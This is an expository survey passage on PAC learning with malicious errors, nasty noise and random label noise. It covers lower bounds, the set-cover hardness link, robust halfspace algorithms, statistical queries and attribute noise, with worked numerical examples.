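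Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that a randomised hypothesis can never guarantee an error below half the earlier lower bound of η/(1 − η) for fixed labels. They could approach half the bound only with a sample larger than the whole set of possible instances, which lets the learner memorise labels. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension, they reached 6/7 of the earlier bound, and their learner had to solve what they called a "challenging combinatorial problem". At a corruption rate of η = 1/11, this gives an error of 8.6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for fixed labels and a lower limit of 5 per cent for randomised hypotheses.

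The question of whether a learner could reach one half with a reasonable sample stayed open for 27 years. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, answered it with a learner that comes within any chosen margin α of the ideal figure and needs on the order of d/α² examples. The learner does not know which examples are genuine, so it looks for a hypothesis that does well on *every* subset of the right size that some concept in the class fits perfectly, since the genuine examples must be one of these subsets. To show that such a hypothesis exists, Blanc treats the search as a game against an opponent who picks the concept. By the minimax theorem, it is enough to find a good reply to each random mixture of concepts, which is much easier. The resulting hypothesis mixes majority votes, each among at most seven concepts. If a computer can minimise disagreements for the class, it can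 find this hypothesis efficiently by solving that problem about 1/α times.

A hypothesis that classifies vipers by coin toss is still wrong half the time about the one animal in doubt, but the improvement often carries over to fixed labels. Blanc points out that the old floor depends on a single "heavy" instance, one that accounts for a substantial share of the probability. If the doubtful 10 per cent instead consists of a million distinguishable vipers, each equally rare, the learner can toss a coin once for each viper and keep the result as its permanent label. About half the labels will be right, so the error is again about 5 per cent, without any randomness at prediction time. Where an instance is heavy, Blanc suggests that in practice one could often memorise its label. That presumably requires a label from a trustworthy source, because the adversary in Theorem 1 has corrupted exactly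 the heavy instance's labels.

### The conditions behind the limit

The limit applies to the worst distribution, and a learner can survive much more corruption under some others. Suppose each rule tests whether an instance has an odd number of attributes from some list. When all instances are equally likely, any two such rules disagree on exactly half of them. A wrong rule then contradicts at least (1 − η)/2 of a large sample, while the target contradicts at most η, so minimising disagreements finds the target exactly for any error rate below one third. The adversary in Theorem 1 needs two targets that differ only on a small share of the probability, and no such pair exists here. Diochnos calls the distribution in the proof "pathological", although it is not unusual for plausible rules to disagree on rare cases.

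The error in the theorem is also an average over all inputs, so a hypothesis can have an error below ε and still be wrong about every member of a rare kind, such as the midget lions. The same proof shows how few false examples an adversary needs to cause this. If an instance has probability p, an error rate of p/(1 + p) lets the adversary make its two labels equally common in the sample. For an instance that occurs once in a million examples, that is about one false example in a million, and the average error would barely change.

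The theorem measures corruption as a fraction of the data. If the adversary can supply only a fixed number of false examples, more genuine data helps, just as more questions help against a fixed number of lies. With a thousand false examples, the floor falls from 10 per cent in a sample of 11,000 to 0.1 per cent in a sample of a million. Diochnos uses "poisoning" rather than "noise" when the adversary has a budget and chooses which examples to corrupt. This choice makes the adversary stronger, and under nasty noise the floor for fixed labels rises to 2η.

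## Algorithms that learn despite malicious errors, and what limits them

No learner can tolerate a malicious error rate of ε/(1 + ε), but minimising disagreements comes within a constant factor of that limit if running time is unlimited. Kearns and Li found a polynomial-time algorithm that does as well for symmetric functions. Their best algorithms for conjunctions tolerated far less error, and they linked any large improvement to progress on a famous problem in combinatorial optimisation.

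### Minimising disagreements: little data, much computing

A learner does not have to find the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements. Kearns and Li proved that if η is below ε/4, any hypothesis that contradicts at most a fraction ε/2 of the examples from each oracle is good enough, provided that the learner draws

m = (24/ε)(ln |H| + ln(2/δ))

examples from each. For conjunctions over 20 variables, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, m is about 6,200. In a sample of that size, the target contradicts at most 155 examples on average. A hypothesis that is wrong on 10 per cent of the genuine examples contradicts about 600. The dividing line of ε/2 falls at 310, far enough from both figures that chance is unlikely to carry the target above it or any bad hypothesis below it.

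With perfect data, the counting bound for the same settings gives about 250 examples, so the adversary (together with some generous constants in the proof) makes the sample about 25 times larger for each oracle. A sample of that size is manageable, but searching through every conjunction may not be. A computer can check all 3.5 billion conjunctions over 20 variables. With 100 variables, the sample grows only to about 27,000 examples, but there are 5 × 10⁴⁷ conjunctions to check.

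Blanc and colleagues point out that, with unlimited running time, a learner can reach an error of order η for every PAC-learnable class, even under nasty noise. Any difference beyond constant factors in how much corruption classes can tolerate therefore comes from limits on computation.

### Symmetric functions: one decision at a time

Some classes make the search easy. For symmetric functions over three variables, the majority-label procedure needs only two arrays of four counts, P for examples from the positive oracle and N for examples from the negative one. Suppose that the target is "at least two of the three", that ε = 0.1, and that the error rate is ε/8, or 1.25 per cent. In 1,000 examples from each oracle, the adversary gets about 13 turns. He might use them like this:

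| Variables equal to 1 | Correct label | Count in P | Count in N | Label the learner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | negative | 0 | 900 | negative |
| 1 | negative | 13 (all false) | 87 | negative |
| 2 | positive | 10 | 13 (all false) | negative |
| 3 | positive | 977 | 0 | positive |

The adversary won the third row only because genuine examples with exactly two 1s were rare. The hypothesis is wrong on about 1 per cent of positive examples, well within ε. To win a row that held 10 per cent of the genuine positive examples, he would have needed about 99 false examples.

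The procedure is fast because it decides each row separately. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰¹ symmetric functions, but the learner makes only 101 comparisons. Kearns and Li note that the method works for any class where the instances fall into a small number of groups and each rule gives all instances in a group the same label. Up to a constant factor, it also needs no more examples than a learner with perfect data, so tolerating errors does not always require a larger sample.

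Conjunctions do not split up in this way, because two literals may reject many of the same negative examples. The value of adding a literal therefore depends on which others the hypothesis already contains.

### Running a learner many times

Kearns and Li's most general method starts from any polynomial-time learner for perfect data. Suppose this learner needs s examples to reach an error of ε/8 with probability one half. If the error rate η is far below 1/s, a sample of s examples will probably contain no false ones, and the learner works unchanged. To tolerate a rate of about (ln s)/s, they run the learner repeatedly, each time on a fresh sample. Most samples contain false examples and may produce useless hypotheses, but occasionally a sample is clean. They then test the hypotheses on further examples and keep the one with the fewest disagreements.

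For s = 1,000, this raises the tolerable rate from about 0.1 per cent to 0.69 per cent. At the higher rate, about one sample in a thousand is clean. The proof uses a cruder estimate of 1/s², or one in a million, and allows for the learner failing on half of the clean samples. This gives 2s² ln(3/δ) runs, or about 8.2 million for δ = 0.05. Using the exact probability of a clean sample reduces this to about 8,400. The final test needs relatively few examples in either case, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. For ε = 0.1, about 4,800 examples from each oracle are enough to choose among 8.2 million hypotheses.

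Running the algorithm more times cannot raise the error rate it tolerates much further, because at an error rate of 2 per cent, only about one in 600 million samples of 1,000 examples would be free of errors.

Any learner needs at least on the order of d/ε examples for a class of VC dimension d, so the highest malicious error rate this method can tolerate is of order (ε/d) ln(d/ε). For conjunctions, this rate is higher than that of Valiant's procedure by a logarithmic factor. In his 2025 survey, Servedio writes that doing better than (ln s)/s in general, without assumptions about the distribution, still seems "quite challenging".

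The method depends on the adversary's turns coming at random. Under nasty noise, he could put one false example into every batch. The learner could prevent that by shuffling the examples before dividing them up, but a nasty adversary can also remove genuine examples of his choice. Blanc and colleagues proved that this extra power makes little difference to a learner that must work for every distribution, because removing examples has the same effect as changing the distribution they come from. They convert any polynomial-time learner for malicious errors into one for nasty noise, which raises its error by about η.

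### Greedy covering for short conjunctions

A tolerance that shrinks in proportion to the number of attributes is discouraging when the target uses only three attributes out of a thousand. For conjunctions with at most k literals, Kearns and Li gave an algorithm that tolerates a rate of order

ε/(k log(k log n/ε)).

The number of attributes n barely matters, since it enters only through the logarithm of a logarithm.

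The algorithm treats learning as a covering problem. Each literal rejects the examples in which it is false, and the learner looks for a few literals that together reject nearly all the supposed negative examples but hardly any of the supposed positive ones. Suppose a lion is anything that "is large and has claws", and the learner draws 1,000 examples from each oracle at an error rate of 1 per cent. The supposed non-lions are 600 cats, 300 horses, 90 mice and 10 lionesses that the adversary put there. The supposed lions are 990 real lions, half of them lionesses, and 10 mice, also from the adversary.

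| Literal | Supposed non-lions it rejects | Supposed lions it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| is large | 690 | 10 |
| has claws | 390 | 10 |
| has a mane | 700 | 505 |

At each step, the algorithm adds the literal that rejects the fewest supposed lions for each *additional* non-lion it rejects. It starts with "is large". Of the 310 non-lions that remain, "has claws" rejects the 300 horses, so the algorithm adds that next. It has now rejected 990 non-lions and may stop, because with ε = 0.1 it needs to reject only 950. If it had to reject all 1,000, it would have to add "has a mane" to reject the ten lionesses, and it would then reject half of all lions.

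Kearns and Li proved that greedy choices, though not always the best, reject at most about 2 ln m times the lowest possible number of positive examples, apart from a small constant. Each of the target's k literals rejects only false positive examples, so together they reject at most a fraction kη of the positive examples. The greedy hypothesis therefore rejects at most kη times a logarithmic factor, which stays below ε at the rate given above.

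A learner that sees only one kind of example cannot benefit this way, because its much lower limit applies even to conjunctions of a single literal.

### The link to set cover

The covering problem also explains why better algorithms for conjunctions are hard to find. The *set cover* problem is to find the cheapest collection of sets that together contain every element. For example, a company may want to hire translators who between them speak 50 languages, for the lowest total salary. The problem is NP-hard, which means that an exact polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. The greedy method comes within a factor of about ln m of the lowest cost, where m is the number of elements.

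Kearns and Li showed how to turn any such problem into one of learning a conjunction from examples with errors. Each variable stands for one translator, and a conjunction of variables stands for a team.

- For each language, there is a negative example with a 0 for every translator who speaks it and a 1 for everyone else. A conjunction rejects this example only if the team includes a speaker of the language, so a conjunction that rejects all the negative examples is a complete team.
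- For each translator, the positive oracle returns an example with a 0 for that translator alone, with a probability proportional to the salary. A conjunction rejects the example if the team includes the translator, so the share of positive examples it rejects is proportional to the team's total salary.

If the target is the cheapest complete team, any positive examples it rejects must be errors, because a target accepts all genuine positive examples. The error rate is then the team's salary in these units. A learner that tolerates a rate of ε/r will therefore find a complete team that costs at most 2r times as much as the cheapest. The factor of 2 arises because nobody knows the lowest salary in advance, so the procedure has to keep halving ε.

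When Kearns and Li wrote, the greedy method was the best one known for set cover, so a learner with r much smaller than log n would have been a breakthrough. In 2014 Irit Dinur and David Steurer completed a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can beat the factor ln m by any constant proportion unless P = NP. A polynomial-time learner that outputs conjunctions therefore almost certainly cannot tolerate malicious errors at a rate above the order of ε/log n.

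A similar equivalence holds for every class. An algorithm that always comes within a factor r of the fewest possible disagreements yields a learner that tolerates a malicious error rate of ε/8r. Conversely, a learner that tolerates a rate of ε/r yields an algorithm that comes within a factor 2r. Anyone looking for an error-tolerant learner can therefore work on an optimisation problem that involves no adversary or distribution.

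No amount of computing can overcome the limit of ε/(1 + ε), but the set cover obstacle applies only to polynomial-time learners whose hypotheses are conjunctions. Servedio describes a slower method, by Adam Kalai and colleagues, that predicts almost as well as the best conjunction on any distribution of labelled examples. Its running time is n to a power of order √(n log(1/ε)), which for large n is far less than the 3ⁿ steps of an exhaustive search but still more than any polynomial.

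### Linear separators

Later research concentrated on a richer class, *linear separators*, also called halfspaces. A linear separator gives each of d attributes a weight and compares the weighted sum with a threshold. Geometrically, it is a flat boundary that divides d-dimensional space in two. Conjunctions are a special case, since "x1 and x2 and x3" means that the three variables add up to at least 3.

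With perfect data, linear programming finds a linear separator in polynomial time. The method of repeated runs tolerates a malicious error rate of about ε/d under an arbitrary distribution. Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013) recount in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* that nobody improved on this for many years.

*Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) cites proofs that learning linear separators is intractable, under standard assumptions, when an adversary chooses which labels are wrong and the distribution is arbitrary. A malicious adversary can produce the same kind of data by supplying the mislabelled examples himself, with the correctly labelled ones serving as genuine draws from some distribution. Progress therefore required assumptions about the genuine examples. If an assumption is false, the guarantee can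 fail without any sign that it has, so some recent algorithms test the assumption before they output a hypothesis. Such a test is presumably harder to design against a malicious adversary, who can alter the instances as well as the labels.

Researchers have mostly relied on two assumptions. One is a *margin*, meaning that no genuine example lies within a distance γ of the boundary. The other is that the genuine examples follow an *isotropic log-concave* distribution, which has a single peak and thin tails, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. The normal distribution is the best-known example. The table gives the malicious error rates that polynomial-time algorithms tolerate, omitting constant factors and, in two rows, logarithmic factors.

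| Year and method | Assumption about genuine examples | Tolerated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1988, repeated runs | none | ε/d (with logarithms) |
| 2003, smooth boosting | margin γ | εγ |
| 2005, removing close pairs | uniform on a sphere | ε/d^(1/4) (with logarithms) |
| 2009, outlier removal | uniform on a sphere | ε²/log(d/ε) |
| 2009, outlier removal | isotropic log-concave | ε³/log²(d/ε) |
| 2013, localisation | isotropic log-concave | ε |
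| 2020, hinge loss | mixture of log-concave clusters, with a margin γ of at least order log(1/ε)/√d | γ |
| 2024, reweighted hinge loss | the same, with at most 64 clusters | a constant |

Rocco Servedio's smooth boosting caps the weight of any single training example, which fixes a weakness of ordinary boosting. Ordinary boosting trains a series of crude rules and lets them vote, with each new rule trained mainly on the examples that earlier rules got wrong. The rules keep getting false examples wrong, so those examples gain more and more weight. How much the cap raises the tolerated rate of false examples depends on the margin γ. If γ is as small as 1/d, the rate is no better than that of repeated runs.

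In 2009, Adam Klivans, Philip Long and Servedio instead looked for the combined effect of false examples on the data. To tilt the boundary, false examples have to push in the same direction, which makes the variance in that direction unusually large. Their algorithm finds such directions and discards the most extreme examples along them.

Awasthi and colleagues improved the tolerable error rate to order ε by working in stages. Each stage uses only the examples in a band around the current boundary, because all the separators still under consideration classify almost everything outside it alike. Suppose that ε is 1 per cent and that 0.1 per cent of the examples are false. By the last stage, the band holds roughly 1 per cent of the genuine examples. If the adversary puts all the false examples there, they make up about one in eleven of the examples in the band. The algorithm can tolerate this,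 because a separator that is wrong on a tenth of the band adds only 0.1 per cent to the total error.

The adversary can also exploit the way the algorithm measures error. The number of errors is too hard to minimise directly, so the algorithm, like most practical methods, minimises a substitute. This is the *hinge loss*, which grows with an example's distance on the wrong side of the boundary. A false example far enough on the wrong side can therefore outweigh thousands of genuine ones, just as the miscopied 1,000 distorted the mean. To prevent this, Awasthi and colleagues first give each example a weight between 0 and 1, chosen so that the weighted variance is no larger than genuine examples would produce.

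The highest rate of malicious errors that any algorithm can tolerate here is of order ε, even for the uniform distribution on a sphere. Two separators at a small angle to each other disagree only on a thin wedge, which the adversary can fill with false examples.

Fixing the distribution can also make a nasty adversary much stronger than a malicious one. Blanc and colleagues constructed classes for which the malicious error rate that polynomial-time learners tolerate under the uniform distribution exceeds the nasty rate by any chosen factor. Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist, as most of cryptography does. The classes are artificial, built around a secret key in an error-correcting code, and linear separators do not seem to have this gap. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) cites algorithms that tolerate nasty noise at a rate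 of order ε for normal distributions (2018) and isotropic log-concave ones (2023).

### Robust estimation in many dimensions

The variance check also solved an old problem in robust statistics. The median works well for estimating a single number from corrupted data, but taking the median of each coordinate works badly in many dimensions. If 1 per cent of the data is bad, an adversary can shift the median of a normal distribution by about 0.013 standard deviations. Over 10,000 coordinates, these shifts combine to move the estimate by about 1.3 standard deviations. Better estimators existed, but they took too long to compute.

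In 2016 Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues, and separately Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala, published polynomial-time estimators whose error grows little or not at all with the number of dimensions. Variance can help reveal corrupted data. Suppose an adversary controls 1 per cent of the data and wants to move the mean by one standard deviation. The adversary's points must lie about 100 standard deviations away, which adds about 100 to a variance that should be 1. An algorithm that finds the direction of largest variance will detect this and can remove or down-weight the extreme points. If the adversary moves the mean by only 0.1 standard deviations, the points lie 10 standard deviations away and add 1 to the variance, which is much harder to detect.

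These estimators still need most of the data to be genuine. In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017), Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant (not Leslie) asked what a learner can do when most of the data is not genuine. If only a fifth of it is, an adversary can fabricate four other data sets that look just as plausible, and no algorithm can tell which is real. Charikar and colleagues therefore let the learner output a list of answers, at least one of which must be good. The list has of order 1/α answers, where α is the fraction of the data that is genuine. A small amount of trusted data is then enough to choose from the list. Their method covers many problems in which the learner minimises a convex loss, provided the genuine examples do not vary too much.

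### Constant error rates

For linear separators, every rate in the table before the last row shrinks with ε, the error the user demands, or with the margin. The rate that Shen's algorithm tolerates depends on neither. The algorithm weights the examples once, in much the same way as Awasthi and colleagues do, and then minimises the weighted hinge loss.

This result is consistent with the limit of ε/(1 + ε) because its assumptions rule out the adversary's usual strategy. The genuine examples form at most 64 clusters of equal weight, and the margin keeps each cluster entirely on one side of the boundary. Two possible targets that disagree at all must therefore disagree on a whole cluster, which holds at least 1/64 of the data. An adversary with a much lower error rate cannot imitate a whole cluster. The preprint *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace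 Learning* (Li, 2026) confirms that the number of clusters matters. If there may be about 1/η of them, no learner can guarantee an error below η/(2(1 − η)), whatever the margin.

Shen proves the result for constant error rates up to 2⁻³², or one false example in 4.3 billion. For d = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 270 billion examples, of which about 60 would be false at that rate. Every genuine example must also lie at least 48 of its cluster's standard deviations from the boundary. Shen made little effort to optimise the constants, but he says his approach cannot come close to the natural limit of one half. A follow-up, *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025), extends the result to separators that use only s of the d attributes, with a sample size that grows with s and log d.

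Li attributes the low tolerance to the variance check. At an error rate of 1 per cent, false examples 10 standard deviations away add only 1 to the variance, so the check misses them. The average fourth power of the distance would reveal them, because they add 100 to an average that is 3 for a normal distribution. An algorithm that checks higher powers tolerates more errors but takes longer, and its tolerance still never approaches one half.

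The required margin also grows with log(1/ε), so a user who wants a smaller error needs better-separated data. This is odd because the data do not depend on the error the user wants. Li proves that algorithms that check the data once in this way need either a larger margin or a longer running time to reach a smaller error. The proof does not cover algorithms that work in stages, and Shen expects that using his method inside the staged procedure of Awasthi and colleagues would remove the logarithm.

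## Random label noise and learning from statistics

If a malicious adversary can replace both instances and labels, no learner can guarantee an error below ε once he corrupts roughly a fraction ε of the examples. In 1988 Angluin and Laird studied a milder fault called random label noise, in which the instance is always intact but each label is flipped independently with probability η. A learner can cope with any η below one half. Their illustration is a customs official learning to recognise smugglers on sight. Inspectors search every traveller, but they occasionally overlook a hidden package or blame an innocent traveller for contraband that someone else put in his luggage. The official therefore sees real travellers, some of them with wrong verdicts.

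### Why the target still fits best

A hypothesis with true error e disagrees with a noisy example in two cases. Either the label is correct and the hypothesis is wrong, which has probability (1 − η)e, or the label is wrong and the hypothesis is right, which has probability η(1 − e). The observed disagreement rate is the sum of the two:

η + (1 − 2η)e.

If η is 0.3, the target disagrees with 30 per cent of the examples, and a hypothesis with a true error of 10 per cent disagrees with 34 per cent. As long as η is below one half, a larger true error always means a larger disagreement rate. The noise therefore leaves the ranking of the hypotheses unchanged, and minimising disagreements still works. Diochnos points out that the ranking stays the same even when no available hypothesis matches the target exactly.

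The noise does shrink the gaps between hypotheses. Here the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 4, and in general it shrinks by the factor 1 − 2η. Telling apart two frequencies that differ by g takes on the order of 1/g² observations, so the sample has to grow as 1/(1 − 2η)². For a finite set of |H| hypotheses, Diochnos gives Angluin and Laird's bound as

m = 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

The table applies it to conjunctions over 20 variables, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

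| Error rate η | Disagreement rate of the target | Disagreement rate at a true error of 10% | Sufficient sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 8,000 |
| 30% | 30% | 34% | 32,000 |
| 45% | 45% | 46% | 513,000 |
| 49% | 49% | 49.2% | 12.8 million |

Philip Laird had already proved a better bound in his 1987 dissertation, in which the sample grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

The learner does not need to know η in advance. Because the target's disagreement rate is η and every other hypothesis has at least that rate, the lowest rate among the hypotheses on a large sample is a good estimate of η. Angluin and Laird's procedure guesses an upper bound on η of 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to 1/2 each time. It draws a larger sample for each guess and stops when some hypothesis has a disagreement rate clearly below the guess. With η = 0.3, it will very probably reject 1/4 and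 stop at 3/8 or 7/16.

### Avoiding the search for the best fit

Finding the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements can still take too long. Angluin and Laird proved that the problem is NP-hard even for conjunctions without negated variables. Their proof resembles Kearns and Li's translator construction in the special case where exactly two translators speak each language and all translators earn the same. With n translators, the negative example for each language appears n + 1 times, so leaving a language uncovered causes more disagreements than hiring everyone. The conjunction with the fewest disagreements therefore corresponds to the smallest team that covers every language.

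This rules out one method of learning, but Angluin and Laird found another that avoids the search. It learns k-CNF formulas, which are conjunctions of clauses that each join at most k literals with "or". When k = 1, each clause is a single literal, so the formula is an ordinary conjunction. The procedure takes the examples in which a given literal is false and computes the share labelled positive. If the literal belongs to the target, all these examples are truly negative, so the share is η. If a fraction q of them are truly positive, the share is η + (1 − 2η)q.

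Suppose that out of every 100 animals, 10 are male lions, 20 are lionesses, 40 are cats and 30 are horses, and that 30 per cent of the labels are wrong. Among animals without claws, all of them horses, 30 per cent are labelled "lion". Among animals without a mane, one third are lionesses, so about 43 per cent are labelled "lion". The procedure keeps "has claws" and drops "has a mane". Valiant's original deletion procedure would have dropped "has claws" at the first horse labelled "lion".

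If a literal is false in very few examples, the procedure cannot estimate its share accurately, but keeping or dropping such a literal hardly affects the error. The method depends on intact instances, because the learner has to measure how often each literal is false.

### Kearns's statistical queries

Angluin and Laird's procedure uses only averages over many examples. Kearns made this restriction the definition of a new model, which he first presented in 1993. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) replaces the supply of examples with an oracle that answers questions about the whole population.

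A *statistical query* consists of a function χ, which assigns 0 or 1 to every labelled example, and a tolerance τ. The oracle may return any number within τ of the probability that χ equals 1 on a random, correctly labelled example. A learner might ask what share of animals are lions without a mane, with a tolerance of 0.01. If the true share is 20 per cent, the oracle may answer anything from 19 to 21 per cent. An efficient learner may make only polynomially many queries, each with a χ that is quick to compute. The tolerance must not be too small either, so 1/τ must also be bounded by a polynomial.

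Valiant's procedure for conjunctions fits this form with little change. For each of the 2n literals, the learner queries the probability that an example has a positive label and makes the literal false, with tolerance ε/4n. This probability is zero for every literal in the target, so the learner keeps the literals whose estimates are at most ε/4n. Any extra literal it keeps has a true probability of at most ε/2n, so the total error is at most ε, as in the original procedure.

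A learner with noisy examples can work out the answers for itself. Let Q be the frequency of χ = 1 in the noisy data. Let p be the share of instances for which the label affects the value of χ, and r the share for which χ equals 1 whatever the label. The noise changes the value of χ only on the first group, and a little algebra gives the true probability:

P = (Q − ηp − 2ηr) / (1 − 2η).

The learner can estimate p and r without the labels. In the query about lions without a mane, the label matters for the 60 per cent of animals that have no mane, and r is zero. With η = 0.3, about 26 per cent of the noisy examples show a maneless animal labelled "lion". The formula gives (0.26 − 0.18)/0.4 = 0.2, which is the correct proportion.

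Dividing by 0.4 also multiplies any sampling error by 2.5, so the learner needs about 6.25 times as many examples, the same factor as before. If η is unknown, the learner can run the algorithm with each of a series of closely spaced values and keep the hypothesis that disagrees least with fresh noisy data.

Any efficient algorithm that learns from statistical queries can also learn from examples with random label noise at any rate below one half. Before this result, researchers had to find a new method for each concept class. For nearly every class known to be learnable from perfect data, Kearns could convert an existing algorithm to use statistical queries, although some took more work than others. For instance, if the instances are spread evenly over a sphere in n dimensions, the error of a linear separator through the centre is proportional to its angle with the target. A learner can thus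 find the target by asking for the errors of n separators that point in different directions.

In 1996 Avrim Blum, Alan Frieze, Ravi Kannan and Santosh Vempala extended noise-tolerant learning of linear separators to arbitrary distributions. Under malicious errors, however, the tolerated error rate for arbitrary distributions is still only about ε/d.

### Parity and the limits of statistics

This approach does not work for one important class, the *parity* rules. A parity rule has a secret list of attributes and labels an instance 1 if the instance has an odd number of them. When the data has no errors, each example gives an equation in arithmetic modulo 2. For example, if 110 has label 1, then exactly one of the first two attributes is on the list. With enough equations, the learner can find the list by Gaussian elimination.

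Kearns proved that no algorithm that relies on statistical queries can learn parity rules efficiently. When all instances are equally likely, any two parity rules disagree on exactly half of them. As a result, the answer to any fixed query has a variance of at most 1/2ⁿ⁺² over a random choice of rule on n attributes. With 100 attributes, the standard deviation is less than one part in 10¹⁵. The oracle can therefore give the same reply for almost every rule and stay within any reasonable tolerance. The proof needs no unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP, because the answers do not contain enough information to identify the rule.

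Noisy examples still contain enough information to identify the rule. For 100 attributes, with η = 0.3, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Angluin and Laird's bound implies that about 91,000 examples are enough for a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ rules to compare, and nobody has found a polynomial-time method. Gaussian elimination fails because it adds many equations together. The sum of two labels, each wrong with probability 0.3, is wrong with probability 0.42. For a sum of 50 labels, the probability of being right exceeds one half by less than 10⁻²⁰. Cryptographers now build encryption schemes on the assumption that this problem is hard.

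Kearns left open whether every class that is efficiently learnable with random label noise is also learnable from statistical queries. In 2000 Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman showed that some are not, at least for a fixed noise rate. Their algorithm also adds equations together, but it starts with a vast supply and picks pairs that agree on a block of attributes. Adding a pair cancels the entire block at once, so the final equations combine only about √n examples. For parity over n attributes, this takes 2 to a power of order n/log n steps, slightly fewer than trying every list.

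They then considered rules that may use only the first k attributes, where k is about log n · log log n. Their algorithm learns these rules in time polynomial in n. A statistical query learner would need more than polynomially many queries, because the number of possible rules, 2ᵏ, grows faster than any polynomial in n. This class of rules is narrow and artificial, and most known algorithms that tolerate random label noise are still based on statistical queries.

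### Statistical queries with malicious errors

In 1993 Scott Decatur applied the same model to malicious errors. An adversary with error rate η can shift the frequency of any event by at most η. If this shift and the sampling error together stay within the tolerance τ, every answer the learner computes is valid, and the algorithm succeeds without correction. A statistical query algorithm therefore tolerates malicious errors at a rate proportional to τ.

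For the conjunction learner with 20 variables and ε = 0.1, the tolerance is 1/800. If the adversary may use half of that, the learner withstands malicious errors in 1 of 1,600 examples. The same algorithm can withstand random flips of 30 or even 49 per cent of the labels, because it knows how random flips change each frequency and can reverse the change. It cannot do this for malicious errors because it does not know what shift the adversary has chosen.

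Decatur's method does better with algorithms that use coarser queries. For conjunctions of k literals, he obtained a tolerable error rate that does not depend on the number of irrelevant attributes, which appears in Kearns and Li's bound as the logarithm of a logarithm. Javed Aslam and Decatur later let the learner request answers within a certain percentage of the true value instead of within a fixed distance. This brought the number of examples needed under malicious errors close to the minimum.

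### When an adversary chooses the labels

Random label noise is weaker than malicious errors because the instances stay intact and nobody chooses the labels. Robert Sloan's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Computational Learning Theory* (Sloan 1989), separates these two differences. It lets an all-knowing adversary choose the labels of randomly selected examples, but not change the instances. Sloan proved that minimising disagreements needs no more examples against this adversary than against random label flips at the same rate.

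To see why, suppose that labels first flip at random, and the adversary then restores any of the flipped labels he chooses. Each restored label removes one disagreement from the target's count and at most one from any rival's, so the target's lead never shrinks. Diochnos remarks that "malicious" is a slightly paradoxical name for this kind of noise, because the adversary can only choose to make fewer errors.

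The adversary can concentrate his errors on some kinds of instance, such as travellers who are hard to judge. But he can corrupt at most a fraction η of the labels for each kind, so the correct label keeps its majority everywhere. An example from Angluin and Laird shows what can happen when only the overall error rate is limited. Two instances, a and b, are both positive, and b accounts for 90 per cent of the distribution. If 60 per cent of the labels for a and 48 per cent of those for b are wrong, the target disagrees with 49.2 per cent of the examples overall, which is still below one half. But a rule that accepts only b disagrees with just 47.2 per cent.

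Sloan's theorem concerns the amount of data, not computing time. He found a polynomial-time learner for k-DNF formulas under this noise. For linear separators, the first polynomial-time guarantee under an arbitrary distribution came only in 2019, from Ilias Diakonikolas, Themis Gouleakis and Christos Tzamos. They studied the closely related *Massart noise*, in which each instance has its own flip probability of at most η. Their hypothesis disagrees with about a fraction η of the noisy labels, even if far fewer labels are wrong. Kearns's correction formula does not apply here because it requires the same flip rate for every instance.

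### When an adversary chooses the examples

The adversary becomes much stronger if he can also choose which examples to mislabel. Suppose a rare kind of animal makes up 100 of 1,000 examples. An adversary who may change any 51 labels can mislabel most of these animals and make the learner misclassify the whole kind. He has corrupted 5.1 per cent of the sample and caused an error of 10 per cent. If the examples he could mislabel were picked at random at the same rate, only about five of them would be these animals. Diochnos gives an example of this attack for symmetric functions, where changing slightly more than a fraction ε/2 of the labels forces every learner that minimises disagreements to an error of at least ε.

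This contradicts a corollary in Sloan's thesis, which extends his theorem to an adversary who sees the whole sample and mislabels any fraction below one half. Sloan argued that the adversary gains nothing by correcting one wrong label and falsifying another example's label. This exchange leaves the target's count of disagreements with the labels unchanged, but it lowers the count by two for a rival rule that differs from the target only on the newly falsified example. Repeating such exchanges can make the rival fit the sample better than the target does.

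Choosing when errors occur does not help an adversary who must choose before seeing the examples. Kearns considered an adversary who sets the probability of a label flip at each position in the sample before the examples are drawn. He may set some of these probabilities to 0 and others to 1, as long as the average never exceeds η, so the errors can come in a long burst. The learner only has to shuffle the sample, because the flip probabilities do not depend on the instances. Kearns proved that a class is efficiently learnable under this noise exactly when it is efficiently learnable under ordinary random label noise.

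### Noise in the attributes

Errors in the instances can severely impair learning even when they are random and every label is correct. Sloan studied noise that flips each attribute independently with probability η. He proved that for most common classes, minimising disagreements can fail once η reaches ε.

Suppose that the target is "is large and has claws", that 90 per cent of the animals are lions and 10 per cent are horses, and that the record of "has claws" is wrong 15 per cent of the time. (Errors in "is large" make no difference to the comparison, so the example leaves them out.)

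| Animal and recorded attributes | Share of examples | Rule that disagrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| lion, claws | 76.5% | neither |
| lion, no claws | 13.5% | "is large and has claws" |
| horse, no claws | 8.5% | "is large" |
| horse, claws | 1.5% | both |

The correct rule disagrees with 15 per cent of the examples, while "is large" disagrees with only 10 per cent, even though it misclassifies every horse. The noise has made so many lions look like horses that they outnumber the real horses. Sloan noted that J. Ross Quinlan's experiments had found errors in attributes less harmful than errors in labels, and suggested that the theory's use of worst-case distributions might explain why its results differed from Quinlan's.

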